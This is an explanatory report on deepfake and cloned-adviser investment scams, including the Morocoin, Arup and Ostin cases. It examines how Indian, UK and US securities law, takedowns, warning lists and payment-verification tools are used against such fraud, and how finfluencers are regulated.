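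It is hard to tell how much money people lose to such videos. BSE's April warning gave no figure for losses. *LCQ9*, a written answer from the Hong Kong government to a legislator, says police counted 21 online deepfake clips of officials and celebrities between November 2023 and May 2024. They had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result. This is weak evidence that the clips are harmless, because the period was short and early, and someone who loses money in a chat group months later may not connect the loss with the clip that led there.

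Several Indian rules fit the fakes that BSE has warned about, although its warnings do not identify which rules were broken. People who give stock tips for a fee in private groups generally need to register with SEBI, and SEBI's 2003 fraud regulations forbid spreading false information that is likely to influence investors. Cheating by impersonation through a computer is also a crime under the Information Technology Act, punishable by up to three years in prison. Police could charge whoever made the video and whoever ran the group. If the tips concerned real shares, SEBI could also pursue anyone who bought the shares beforehand and sold them to viewers. That may be its best chance of finding a culprit, because the sellers would have left records with an Indian broker.

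In *SEC v. Morocoin*, filed in Colorado in December 2025, the SEC sued seven companies: four WhatsApp clubs and three allegedly fake crypto trading platforms. The SEC alleges in a single sentence of its complaint that "some" of the clubs' adverts used deepfakes, whereas The Record reported that many did.

Each club had an invented "professor" who commented on the markets and an invented "assistant" who handled daily conversation. Both sent members trading tips that they falsely attributed to AI. In one club they used names such as "Richard Dill" and "Daisy Akemi", according to Reddit posts cited by The Hacker News (2025). A famous face is useful in a short advert, but an invented professor can talk to members for months because there is no real person to disown the messages.

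The clubs sent members to the platforms to buy newly issued tokens in companies that did not exist. One, SatCommTech, was supposedly a satellite communications company, and a professor said that his AI program valued it at $20 billion. An investor who put in about $1 million, partly with a fictitious loan from the platform, believed that his stake had grown to about $28 million. When members tried to withdraw, the platforms demanded that they first repay the loans with outside money. The platforms also posted notices of a fictitious SEC investigation that would supposedly freeze accounts for about three years, and offered faster withdrawals for a fee.

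The SEC traced $7.4 million in crypto assets from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary currency from 26. Even if no investor is in both groups, the average loss was about $169,000, roughly four times the average alleged in Cryptoaiml.

The SEC charged all seven companies under Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. It charged the platforms under all of Section 17(a), but the clubs only under the parts that cover schemes and fraudulent practices, probably because the investors' money went to the platforms. To bring the case under securities law, it argued that the fictitious tokens were investment contracts, which American law treats as securities. The charges depend very little on the deepfake videos, which are missing from the complaint's list of the clubs' main deceptions. That list covers the supposed professionals, the legitimacy of the platforms and the AI software.

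It named no individual, although it alleged that one person in Beijing paid to register three of the clubs. People who knowingly ran the chats or recruited members could be liable under the same provisions. The prominent professionals in the adverts are victims. In a separate case over a registration form, a court entered a default judgment against one of the clubs in April 2026 after the club did not appear, according to the SEC (2026).

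### Fakes aimed at finance staff

Impostors can also deceive a company's own employees. SEBI's *Caution to Regulated entities and listed companies* (2026), issued on 17 July, describes the "Boss Scam", which India's cybercrime coordination centre had reported to SEBI. In one version, fraudsters clone a chief executive's voice or appear as the executive on a video call, and tell a finance officer to send money to a mule account, an account lent or sold to criminals. They may add that the officer must keep quiet because the transaction is unpublished price-sensitive information, which insider trading rules forbid staff at listed companies to leak. The fraudsters use this legal duty to stop the officer from asking a colleague.

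The other version does not need AI. The fraudsters send the chief executive a compressed file, and the executive forwards it to the finance officer, who opens it because it came from the real boss. Malicious software then takes over the officer's WhatsApp account, which the fraudsters use to order payments. If they gain control of the whole device, they can save their own number under the chief executive's name.

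SEBI advised companies to confirm requests by calling senior staff and never to transfer money solely on instructions received over social media. Calling fails as a check if the number is taken from a compromised phone, so it should come from a separate record.

Arup, a British engineering company, suffered the best-known loss of this kind. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer at the British head office, with an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The employee then authorised payments of about HK$200 million (US$26 million). Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported 15 transfers, and the Hong Kong government said they went to five local bank accounts. Police did not name the company at first, but Arup later confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images,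 according to MyJoyOnline.

Police believe that the fraudsters in the Arup case made the video conference in advance from public video and audio of the company officer, so there was no interaction with the employee. The case is nevertheless often cited as proof that AI can impersonate someone in a live conversation. After giving the instruction, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by text message. A question they had not prepared for might have exposed them, but the case dates from early 2024, and a company should not rely on such a test against newer tools.

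In a similar case in Singapore, a man joined a Zoom call in March 2025 with a deepfake of his company's chief executive, exchanged messages with a supposed lawyer and sent more than US$499,000. He realised it was a fraud the next day, when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). He alerted his bank quickly, which probably made more difference than any means of detecting fakes, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered roughly the whole sum.

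Securities law is of little use against this kind of fraud. The employee sends money without buying or selling a security, so Rule 10b-5 does not apply, and SEBI's warning does not accuse the fraudsters of breaching any securities rule. The natural charges are fraud and money laundering. In Hong Kong, using a false instrument or dealing with the proceeds of a serious crime can bring 14 years in prison, according to the Hong Kong government. In India, police could charge the callers with cheating by impersonation, and the owners of mule accounts with laundering if they knew the money came from crime.

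A securities regulator may still question the defrauded company about its accounting controls. In 2018 the SEC reported on nine listed companies that had together lost nearly $100 million to emails from people posing as executives or suppliers. It charged none of them, but warned listed companies to consider such frauds when designing the accounting controls that the law requires. Arup is privately owned, so it did not face this scrutiny or the risk of a fall in its share price.

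### Ostin Technology and the market price

In other schemes, the impostor aims to raise a share price. These are usually "pump and dump" schemes, in which people who already hold a share promote it dishonestly and then sell. They harm even investors who never see the fake, because those investors pay the inflated price.

Ostin Technology Group, a Nasdaq-listed Cayman Islands company based in Nanjing, said it made display modules. American prosecutors charged its co-chief executive, Lai Kui Sen, and Yan Zhao, who presented himself as a financial adviser. The steps below are allegations from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025).

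On 14 April 2025 Ostin's shares closed at about $0.80. The next day the company sold 9,090,908 new shares to fifteen investors for $5 million, along with warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. On 3 May it exchanged the warrants for about 70.9 million further shares at no charge. The investors had now received almost 80 million shares, about 75% of the total, at an average of 6.25 cents each, when the market price was $3.12. Nothing in the terms stopped them from selling immediately. Ostin disclosed both deals in filings with the SEC, but prosecutors say the filings misled investors by omitting the plan to inflate the price and sell.

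Prosecutors say a promotional campaign began on the day of the first deal. Promoters recruited small investors on social media and moved them to WhatsApp groups, where they impersonated real investment advisers and other financial professionals. They promised returns of 80% to 150% within weeks. They also pressed members to post screenshots proving they had bought Ostin shares, and removed those who refused or raised doubts.

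Meanwhile, Zhao and Sen allegedly helped some of the fifteen open American brokerage accounts. When a broker asked for confirmation that two of them were genuine shareholders, Sen provided it by email. In June he told the broker that the two had no affiliation with Ostin. Shares were sold from accounts that Zhao managed while the price rose. One investor's account took in about $27 million, and the group obtained more than $110 million.

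Ostin's share price peaked at $9.40 on 26 June, 1,075% above its April close, although the company had announced no important business news and had almost quadrupled its number of shares. The price closed that day at $0.55, a fall of about 94% that erased more than $950 million of market value. Much of that was probably paper value on shares the fifteen had not yet sold, so the $110 million is a better measure of what other investors lost.

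Prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy, securities fraud under two statutes and wire fraud. The maximum sentences run from 20 to 25 years, and the authorities have seized nearly $10 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted*. The Rule 10b-5 charge relies on the rule's ban on deceptive schemes, and the act it cites is Sen's signing of an SEC filing on 12 May. Prosecutors therefore do not need to identify who posed as a particular adviser, but they must connect the defendants to the scheme. The promoters and the investors who knowingly sold could face similar charges. In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Yan Zhao and Lai Kui Sen* listed the case as pending.

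The words "AI" and "deepfake" do not appear in the indictment. The deepfake allegations come from the *Shareholder Class Action Complaint* (2026), which Ilay Gordon and six other investors filed in February 2026 against Ostin, Sen and eight other individuals. They allege that sponsored adverts on Instagram and Facebook led to AI-generated videos of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the Goldman Sachs strategist David Kostin, the Israeli prime minister and the actress Gal Gadot, among others. Promoters allegedly also built profiles with the names, photographs and credentials of registered advisers but different contact details. One WhatsApp group used the name of Karen Finerman, a television commentator. Members received instructions, such as to buy Ostin at $4.50 to $5.00 and hold, and a false rumour that a larger company was about to acquire it.

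The shareholders' lawyers collected information from more than 235 victims, so these details are plausible, but no court has tested them. The complaint dates the start of the promotion to about 11 May, almost four weeks later than the indictment does. It also gives a different figure for the price rise, 1,175%, which seems to be an arithmetic error. Caixin Global's *A U.S.-Listed Chinese Microcap Sat at the Center of a $110 Million* (2026) attributes to American prosecutors the claim that deepfakes drove the scheme, and gives a partly different list of the people copied. Prosecutors may have said this elsewhere, but they did not include it in the charges.

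The criminal charges remain the same even if the shareholders are right about the deepfakes. The shareholders' own suit relies on Rule 10b-5 and on a racketeering statute that allows triple damages. In 1995 Congress barred most racketeering claims based on securities fraud, except against people criminally convicted of that fraud, so the racketeering claim may depend on whether the prosecution wins convictions.

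### A fake results announcement

Ostin's co-chief executive was allegedly part of the scheme. Cases are harder when the company is innocent. Suppose a deepfake shows the chief executive of an American manufacturer announcing that quarterly profits have collapsed. The video spreads on social media for an hour and the shares fall by 20%. The company learns of the video when reporters call.

If the person who made the video had bet on the share price falling, the case is straightforward, because Rule 10b-5 and the wire fraud statute both apply. There is a close precedent from before deepfakes. In August 2000, Mark Jakob sent out a fake press release announcing that the chief executive of the technology company Emulex had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Jakob stood to lose heavily on a bet against Emulex. The shares lost about 60% within minutes before Nasdaq halted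 trading. Jakob pleaded guilty and received a 44-month sentence.

A prankster who makes the same video without trading is harder to charge. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, but Rule 10b-5 requires only a deception connected with someone's purchase or sale. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a company's public statement can meet that test if a reasonable investor would rely on it, even if the company did not trade. The SEC would still have to prove intent or recklessness. The case would be difficult if the video looked like satire, and much easier if it looked realistic and was posted while the market was open.

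Someone who shares the video believing it is real has not committed securities fraud, but someone who knows it is fake and shares it to profit may have. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a person who knowingly spreads another's false statement, intending to defraud, can be liable under Rule 10b-5's ban on fraudulent schemes.

A company whose chief executive is deepfaked has not broken the fraud rules. In *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) the Supreme Court held that only the person or body with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, and the company had no authority over the deepfake. American law also imposes no general duty to correct other people's falsehoods. In *State Teachers Retirement Board v. Fluor* (1981) an appeals court held that a company need not correct rumours in the market unless it is responsible for them. Investors would probably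 fail if they argued that a perfect copy of the chief executive differs from a rumour because everyone attributes its words to the company. The test is where the statement actually came from. But the company would lose this protection if, for example, its own investor relations account reposted the video.

Stock exchange rules are stricter. The New York Stock Exchange tells listed companies to deny or clarify false rumours promptly when the market is reacting to them. Nasdaq's softer guidance is that a denial may be appropriate. The exchanges enforce these rules themselves, and investors generally cannot sue over a breach. A company that stayed silent for a day would therefore risk trouble with its exchange and considerable anger, but it probably would not owe damages.

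The company does have to control its own trading. During that hour its executives know the true results and that the video is false, while investors know neither. A finance director who buys shares at the depressed price is probably committing insider trading, and the company should stop any share buyback until it has published a denial.

A company that denies a fake video can be liable for the denial, because it is the company's own statement. Suppose the video shows an executive announcing poor results, and the real results, due in two weeks, are also poor. If the company said that the video was fake and business was strong, its statement would be false, and saying only that the video was fake might be a misleading half-truth. It would be safer to say that the executive made no such announcement, that the company is not commenting on its results, and that it will publish them on the planned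 date. If the fake figures were nearly right, the company would probably be wise to publish the real ones early.

The position is similar in the United Kingdom, where the person who made the video would face the market abuse rules and possibly prosecution for making misleading statements. Listed companies must publish their own inside information as soon as possible, but under FCA guidance, knowing that a rumour is false is unlikely to count as inside information. That guidance is harder to apply when a fake has moved the share price by 20%, because revealing the truth would move it back.

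India has a more specific duty. SEBI requires the 250 largest listed companies to confirm, deny or clarify certain reports in the mainstream media within 24 hours of a material movement in their share price. Any listed company must also answer questions from its stock exchange. SEBI's definition of mainstream media covers newspapers, news channels and similar publishers, but not ordinary social media posts. A deepfake circulating only on Instagram and WhatsApp would not trigger the 24-hour rule until a news outlet reported it.

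## Enforcement when the offender cannot be found

Mark Jakob went to prison for the Emulex hoax because he lived in the United States and investigators could trace him. The people who run cloned-adviser schemes often live abroad and use invented names. To punish them, a regulator has to identify them, serve them with a complaint, obtain records from other countries and then collect whatever a court orders. More than 120 regulators have signed an agreement to exchange bank and brokerage information through their worldwide association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). But the agreement does not oblige them to collect each other's fines, and courts in most countries refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

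SEBI's figures for unpaid penalties understate how often offenders cannot be found, because they omit every operator SEBI never identified. When someone does not pay a penalty, SEBI issues a recovery certificate, which lets it seize the debtor's property, but it can issue one only against someone it has already named and penalised. Rediff's *SEBI Labels Rs 76,293 Crore Dues 'Difficult to Recover'* reports that in March 2024 only 140 of the certificates in the difficult-to-recover category concerned people or companies that SEBI could not trace. They owed about 290 million rupees (roughly $3.5 million), or 0.04% of the category's total. Court cases and court-appointed committees were holding up 95% of the total, and the share was similar a year later, according to a Rediff report of August 2025.

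Regulators therefore use substitutes for ordinary enforcement. They seek judgments against absent defendants, ask platforms to remove posts, warn the public, and offer tools that let investors check whom they are dealing with.

### Default judgments

A default judgment is a court ruling against a defendant who did not appear. In US federal court, the SEC must first deliver its complaint, and a judge can allow delivery by email if the defendant is abroad. If nobody answers, the court generally accepts the factual allegations as true and decides the remedies without a trial. The judgment is as binding as any other, but it is weaker evidence of what happened because nobody has challenged the SEC's account.

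In September 2024 the SEC sued over NanoBit, a supposed crypto trading platform. The SEC's *NanoBit Limited, et al* (2026) summarises its allegations that people posing as financial professionals ran WhatsApp groups, promoted fake sales of new crypto tokens and claimed that a NanoBit affiliate was an SEC-registered broker. The SEC also alleged that no trading took place and that participants wired more than $2 million to bank accounts in Hong Kong. The summary does not mention AI, but the method closely resembles the one alleged in Cryptoaiml. In June 2026 a federal court in New York entered a default judgment against four entities and two individuals.

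Two smaller judgments concern false registration forms. One is against AI Investment Education Foundation, a club in the Morocoin case, and the other is against a similarly named entity described in the SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026). The SEC does not report collecting any money in the three cases.

| Defendants | SEC sued | Court ruled | Total ordered | Penalties within the total |
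|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBit and five others | 17 September 2024 | 16 June 2026 | $5,518,902 | $4,829,004 |
| AI Investment Education Foundation | 13 November 2025 | 20 April 2026 | $1,182,254 | $1,182,254 |
| AI Financial Education Foundation | 13 November 2025 | 26 June 2026 | $1,182,254 | $1,182,254 |

These sums are a poor measure of investors' losses. About 91% of the $7.9 million is penalties, and the entities' penalties are almost identical, probably because the court applied the statutory maximum for one serious violation by a company. In NanoBit, the court ordered the defendants to give up $597,752 in gains, less than a third of the money allegedly wired to Hong Kong.

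A default judgment is still useful if the SEC has found money within reach of an American court, because it gives the agency a claim on that money. It also creates a public record under the defendant's name and makes repeating the violation a contempt of court. The two foundation judgments go further by forbidding the entities' owners and executive officers to file the same kind of form again. But the SEC describes each foundation's chief executive only as "purported", so it is unclear whom the ban binds. The NanoBit judgment came 21 months after the complaint, long enough for someone to empty an account. In the Singapore deepfake case, police recovered almost all the money because the victim alerted his bank within about a day.

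### Takedown requests

Regulators can ask a platform to remove a post, advert or account without knowing who is behind it, which makes takedown requests the most practical tool against anonymous offenders. India uses them on the largest scale. Its securities regulator, SEBI, receives reports of misleading posts or finds them itself, and passes them to companies such as Google, Meta, X and Telegram for removal. The finance ministry told parliament on 23 March 2026 that SEBI had escalated 133,000 items by 28 February, according to the answer reproduced in TaxGuru's *Misuse of Social Media Platform by Financial Influencers* (2026).

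Three weeks earlier, SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, told the news agency ANI that the regulator had removed more than 120,000 misleading posts. Lokmat Times' *SEBI removes 1.2 lakh misleading finfluencer posts, deploys AI 'Sudarshan'* quotes him as saying that SEBI has the power to order removal and that "the platforms cooperate with us". Platforms removed about 90% of what SEBI sent them if the two counts cover the same period and the same kinds of post. Neither source confirms this, so the figure is only a rough indication.

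The total grew quickly from 43,004 in February 2025, as SEBI escalated roughly 7,000 items a month over the following year. The February figure comes from *Fake Investment Apps* (2025), in which India's Ministry of Finance answered an earlier question, as reported in Taxscan's *Rising Threat of Fake Investment Apps*. In October 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran also put monthly removals in the thousands.

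Pandey credited part of this work to Sudarshan, an AI tool that SEBI built in-house. According to exchange4media's *SEBI takes down 1.2 lakh misleading finfluencer posts, steps up AI surveillance* (2026), Sudarshan scans audio, video and text across platforms for breaches of SEBI's rules. Pandey said it works in several languages, which would help in India because an English keyword search would miss a stock tip spoken in Tamil or Bengali.

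Pandey said on 2 March that SEBI was "armed with our own AI tool", but the ministry told parliament on 23 March that SEBI was "currently not using any AI tools" to track misleading securities content across digital platforms. The Week's *Sebi escalated 1.33 lakh manipulative contents to social media platform providers* (2026) reported the ministry's answer in the same terms. Pandey was describing what the tool can do, while the ministry was answering a question about real-time surveillance. Most likely, Sudarshan existed in March, perhaps on trial, but was not yet part of SEBI's routine monitoring. Alternatively, the ministry may have relied on out-of-date information.

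Later statements fit the first explanation a little better. In SEBI's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Pandey lists the launch of "Project Sudarsan" among the year's achievements, along with a separate AI system for reviewing advertisements. On 31 October 2026 he described a five-stage checking process, but The Indian Awaaz's *SEBI Steps Up Measures to Protect Investors from Online Financial Fraud* (2026) reported that the tool "will help identify" violations, which suggests that its main work was still to come. The 133,000 escalations should not be credited to AI, because SEBI had already removed more than 70,000 posts and accounts by the time of an earlier announcement that did not mention the tool, according to Free Press Journal's *SEBI Cracks Down On Misleading Social Media Content, Removes 70,000 Posts*.

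Sudarshan's error rate will matter once SEBI relies on the tool. Pandey accepts that people have a right to teach others about finance, and says SEBI intervenes only when they mislead investors. A tool can find every video that names a share fairly easily, but deciding which ones mislead investors takes judgement. At 7,000 items a month, even a 5% error rate would mean 350 wrongful requests.

### The FCA's week of action

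On 20 April 2026, the FCA and 16 other regulators, including SEBI and the Australian, Hong Kong and Singaporean authorities, began a week of action against people who illegally promote investments on social media. As well as prosecuting influencers it could identify, the FCA asked platforms to take down 120 accounts. Its staff found 1,267 illegal financial adverts on those accounts, and the adverts had reached at least 2,338,372 UK accounts (FCA, 2026). About 66% of the adverts came from firms or individuals already on the FCA's Warning List, its public list of unauthorised and suspicious operators. The advert figures cover only Meta's platforms.

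Checking advertisers' names against a public list could have caught about 836 of the 1,267 adverts (66%) before anyone saw them, without AI or any judgement about the content. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because the FCA does not say whether each name was on the list before its advert first ran, and some advertisers would have changed their names if they had known that a platform was checking. The share of the audience that saw these adverts is also unknown, because the FCA published no breakdown of reach.

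The other 431 or so adverts would have passed that check, since their names were not on the list. A check against the register of authorised firms would have been stricter. According to the FCA, all large platforms already have policies that allow financial adverts aimed at UK consumers only if an authorised firm runs or has approved them. A platform that applied its policy would have to reject any advertiser without authorisation or approval, whether or not it was a known offender. The check could still fail if the advertiser stole an authorised firm's identity or disguised the advert so that the platform did not recognise it as financial. The FCA wants platforms to do more of this checking, and several countries have begun to make it a legal duty.

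### Warnings and shared alert lists

The FCA compiles its Warning List for consumers and can add a name quickly, without proving its case in court. It issued 2,329 warnings in 2025, or about 45 a week. During the week of action it issued 34 new warnings and updated 14, which is an ordinary number for a week unless the FCA counted only warnings about social media promoters.

Regulators also pool their warnings. IOSCO runs I-SCAN, a searchable database of alerts from its members around the world, launched in 2025 and intended for banks and online platforms as well as investors. If a scheme moves from Australia to India, an Indian investor can find the Australian regulator's warning even if SEBI has never heard of the scheme. But a warning often means only that a firm lacks permission in the country that issued it, and the same firm may trade lawfully elsewhere. A platform that blocked every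 listed name worldwide would therefore block some legitimate firms.

All such lists identify schemes by name, which is a weakness because operators can quickly change names. Cryptoaiml's operators allegedly incorporated and filed their American paperwork within two weeks. A regulator usually adds a name only after someone has complained, by which time some investors have already paid. An investor who searches for a new scheme and finds nothing may feel reassured, but an empty result means only that nobody has reported the name. When a scheme clones a real adviser, the name belongs to an honest person, so the alert has to list the false contact details instead.

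Other warnings describe a method, which helps investors recognise a scam even after the names change, though a platform's software could do little with such a description. SEBI's *Caution to Investors on Stock Market Scams through Account Handling Services* (2026), for example, describes self-styled experts who ask for an investor's login, trade in the investor's account and take a share of any profit, while the investor bears all the losses.

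IOSCO has also tried to shift the checking from investors to platforms. Its May 2025 statement urged platforms to do more to reduce financial harm. In November 2025 SEBI wrote to the main social media and search companies in support, asking them to let only SEBI-registered entities advertise investment products and services, and to label genuine trading apps. SEBI has since set up a data link that lets platforms confirm that an advertiser is registered, according to the March 2026 answer that TaxGuru reproduces.

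### Verification by investors

India has built the most elaborate tools for investors to check a payment before making it. Since October 2025, registered brokers and mutual funds have been able to receive money at a special address on the Unified Payments Interface, the country's instant payment system. The address contains "@valid" and a code for the type of firm, such as "brk" for a broker. Only the national payments body issues these addresses, and payers see a thumbs-up inside a green triangle when paying one. SEBI says that all mutual funds, and brokers serving more than 90% of investors, had adopted them by the launch. A companion service, SEBI Check, lets anyone check whether a bank account or payment address belongs to a registered firm.

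Cloned executives are effective because investors can't reliably judge whether a face in a video is real. These tools make that judgment unnecessary if the money can only go to a verified account. A perfect deepfake of the Bombay Stock Exchange's chief executive would not give a fraudster an "@valid" address. A missing symbol is weaker evidence than a visible one, because SEBI introduced the addresses as an extra option and registered firms still accept other kinds of payment. SEBI Check fills that gap if the investor uses it.

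Payment checks do not help when the investor pays only a genuine broker. In the scheme alleged at Ostin, investors bought real shares on a real exchange at a price that others had inflated, so every account they paid would have passed. Nor do the checks stop the account handlers in SEBI's warning, who use the victim's own login. Crypto payments, which made up most of those in Cryptoaiml, also bypass the checks.

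Other Indian measures are weaker. From 1 May 2026 registered firms must show their name and registration number at the top of everything they post on social media. Makarand Joshi, whose firm advises on compliance, told exchange4media that this will make it harder for fraudsters to spread material in the name of genuine firms. The rule will also expose tipsters who have no number. But anyone can copy a number from the public register into a fake profile, so the rule protects investors against impostors only if they or the platform check that the account belongs to the firm. The label that SEBI and Google are introducing for genuine apps in the Play Store is harder to copy because Google controls it, but it will not protect someone who opens a trading website from a link in a chat group.

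Fraudsters also impersonate the regulator. In February 2026 SEBI warned of people posing as its officials and of forged notices on its letterhead demanding payment of a securities tax. That month it also began a pilot in which an AI system from the Indian company Sarvam phones investors in several languages to explain SEBI Check. SEBI published the only number the calls come from. This precaution was necessary, but it may not help people who receive an automated call in SEBI's name without having seen the announcement.

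### False filings as proof of legitimacy

The American equivalent of these checks, also recommended by officials, is to look an adviser up in the SEC's public database. The sham advisers exploited this by getting themselves listed there as "exempt reporting advisers". An adviser that advises only private funds and manages less than $150 million in the United States can use this status instead of registering, and files a shorter version of the usual form, Form ADV. As with Form D, the SEC does not approve what it publishes. An investor who searches for the firm then finds an entry on a government website with an address and a chief executive.

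The two education foundations' forms show how little this takes. AI Investment Education Foundation claimed to manage $1 million from an office in Denver, and AI Financial Education Foundation claimed to manage $10 million from an office in the Denver area. Each said it advised a private fund and that a separate, registered adviser reported the fund's details on its own form. That answer probably spared them from describing a fund that did not exist. The SEC alleged that, in both cases, the business actually occupying the office had never heard of the foundation or its chief executive, and the other adviser had reported no such fund.

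Prosecutors say these were part of a larger operation. In November 2025 a grand jury indicted Guanhua Su, a director of a Hong Kong financial services business, according to the Justice Department's *Hong Kong Businessman Indicted for Role in Filing False SEC Investment Adviser*. He and others allegedly created at least ten shell entities between February 2023 and March 2025 and filed false adviser forms for them. On 13 November the SEC sued six entities that prosecutors link to him, including both foundations and Invesco Alpha, whose name resembles that of the large fund manager Invesco. It had already sued a seventh.

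According to the indictment, others used two of the shells, Bluesky Eagle and Wisdom Capital. In April 2024, people using false identities to pose as the shells' advisers allegedly promised investors in WhatsApp chats returns of 300% to 500% and full compensation for any loss, and told them to buy shares in a Nasdaq-listed company with business in China. Meanwhile, foreign brokerage accounts sold as much as $211 million of the company's shares. On 17 April the price fell by about 88%. The charges are unproven, and Su faces up to five years in prison on each count if convicted. He may never stand trial if he stays in Hong Kong, because the United States suspended its extradition agreement with the territory in 2020.

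A careful reader could still have caught the deception. An exempt reporting adviser is supposed to advise only private funds, so one that coaches ordinary people in a chat group contradicts its own filing. But few investors know this, and the SEC was better placed to check. It already held the forms and could have compared each one with the form that supposedly described the same fund. Instead, it sued about 16 months after the foundations filed their forms.

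### What the published figures measure

Most of the published totals count regulators' actions, and none measures how much money those actions saved investors. SEBI's 133,000 items include unregistered tipsters as well as impostors, and the ministry gave no separate figure for deepfakes. A rising count could mean that there is more fraud, that SEBI finds more of it, or that SEBI now objects to milder posts. Members of parliament also asked whether investors had lost money to impersonators of registered firms, and the ministry replied that SEBI has no such data.

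The FCA's figure of 2.3 million accounts comes closer to measuring harm because it counts the accounts an advert reached, but most people who see an advert ignore it. Removing a scam advert can also come too late, because the advert only needs to stay up long enough to move a few viewers into a private chat group. If the platform removes it the next day, the group continues, and its members may not learn that the advert has gone.

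There is little evidence on reappearance, and most of it is discouraging. The Bombay Stock Exchange reported that one fake of its chief executive came back several times, and SEBI has not said how many removed accounts return under another name. The best measurement is the FCA's 66%, because it shows that operators whom the regulator had publicly named were still buying adverts on the largest platforms. If Meta began to check advertisers against the Warning List, that share should fall almost to zero at the next count. The total number of illegal adverts might fall much less, since some of the same people would return under unlisted names.

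## Finfluencers, real and AI-generated

Cloned advisers are hard to punish because investigators often cannot find out who runs them. Finfluencers, who post about investments to a large social media following, usually appear under their own names. With them, a regulator mainly has to decide whether they are teaching, advertising or giving advice, because the law treats these activities differently. A synthetic finfluencer, an account that posts about investments through an AI-generated presenter or persona, raises the same question and may also hide who runs it.

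Finfluencers influence 62% of investors in India, according to SEBI's latest investor survey. The CFA Institute's *India's Finfluencer Challenge* (2026) examined 48 Indian finfluencers between January and October 2025. Sixteen told followers to buy, hold or sell particular securities, but only three had registered with SEBI, so at least 13 gave explicit recommendations without registration. They did not necessarily break the law, because the duty to register depends partly on payment. The sample also leans towards the biggest accounts, as 26 of the 48 had more than a million followers.

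### Education, promotion and advice

Education means explaining how investing works, such as what a price-earnings ratio measures, without suggesting what a particular security will do next. Promotion means urging people to buy a product or use a service. "Open an account with this broker through my link" is promotion even if the speaker names no share. Advice is an opinion on whether to buy, sell or hold a particular investment, such as "buy this bank below 700 and sell at 760". One video can do all three, and regulators judge it by its content rather than its title.

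| | India | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | No registration, if the teacher gives no tips, claims no returns and does not use recent prices to hint at a security's future | No authorisation | No registration |
| Promotion | Registered firms may not work with unregistered people who give tips or claim returns | A crime unless an authorised firm issues or approves it, or an exemption applies | Lawful, but a promoter paid by the issuer or a dealer must disclose the payment and its amount |
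| Advice | Registration for people who give it for pay | Authorisation for people who advise on particular investments as a business | Registration for people who give it for pay as a business, with an exception for genuine publications |

### India's registration duty and its limits on teaching

India has separate regulations for investment advisers (2013) and research analysts (2014). The adviser rules don't cover advice given in media open to the general public, so a stock tip in an ordinary YouTube video fits more naturally under the research analyst rules. Registration requires qualifications, experience and a minimum net worth. Registered advisers must match their advice to each client's risk appetite, and registered analysts must support their trading recommendations with research reports.

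Since August 2024 SEBI has also barred the firms it regulates, such as brokers and mutual funds, from associating with unregistered people who give advice or make claims about returns. This includes paying them or accepting client referrals from them, which is how many finfluencers earned money from brokers. The ban targets that income through firms that could lose their licences, but it does little against finfluencers who live on fees from followers.

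A teacher could avoid the duty to register by presenting tips as lessons. EconoTimes' *India's SEBI Warns Investors About WhatsApp Stock-Tip Groups* (2026) describes an October 2026 advisory about groups that call their buy and sell tips free investor education, while people linked to the operators post praise for a supposed expert. To make it harder to pass off tips as lessons, SEBI said in a January 2025 circular that a person engaged solely in education should not use prices from the previous three months to indicate a security's future price, even if the security is given a code name.

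An older circular had let exchanges and brokers share price data for education after one day, while educators had to wait three months to use it. Lokmat Times' *SEBI ends market data confusion with uniform 30-day delay rule* (2026) reports that this mismatch drew attention during the appeal of Avadhut Sathe, a trader who taught courses. Since 1 July 2026, a single 30-day delay has applied to both sharing and using the data. Outlook Money's *Sebi revises norms for sharing and usage of price data* (2026) reports that SEBI had heard that one day invited misuse and that three months made the data too stale to teach with. However, SEBI lets the National Institute of Securities Markets, its training body, use day-old prices in its simulation lab.

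A month-old chart can illustrate a pattern as well as today's, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to copy a trade. Using an old chart does not make a recommendation lawful, though. A teacher who uses last year's chart to argue that a named share is about to rise is still giving a view on that share.

### The Sathe case

Sathe founded his academy near Mumbai in 2008. SEBI's *Order in the matter of Avadhut Sathe Trading Academy Private Limited*, an interim order of 4 December 2025, made a preliminary finding that he and the academy had sold unregistered advice as education. They had collected about ₹601 crore from more than 337,000 people (a crore is ten million). SEBI linked ₹546.17 crore of this, about $60 million at the time, to eight courses where it had evidence of unregistered advice, and ordered them to place that sum in locked deposits.

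The evidence included a recording of a class held on 28 April 2025 while the market was open. Sathe told students that he had bought shares in the lender Power Finance Corporation, that he would sell if the price fell to ₹410 and that his first target was about ₹421. A student replied that they had all bought it and that he had placed his own order as soon as he heard. Participants could also pay ₹30,000 to join a WhatsApp group, where SEBI said they received more tips. The regulator examined 34 recommendations and found that participants had traded in line with 33 of them.

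SEBI also accused the academy of using misleading testimonials, an allegation that does not depend on whether the academy was teaching or giving advice. SEBI's lawyer told the appeal tribunal that a homemaker said in one video she had reached ₹1 crore (₹10 million) by trading options, but stock exchange records showed a profit of ₹417,000. Another student said he had bought a motorcycle with his profits, but the records showed a loss. SEBI had warned the academy about such videos in March 2024, but the academy posted three more in 2025.

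*Avadhut Sathe SEBI order* (Mudgill, 2025) reports that SEBI examined the results of 186 participants and found that 121 had lost money in the six months after their course. This undermines the testimonials, but it is weak evidence that the teaching did harm, because SEBI's research has shown that most small traders in India lose money in derivatives whether or not they have taken a course.

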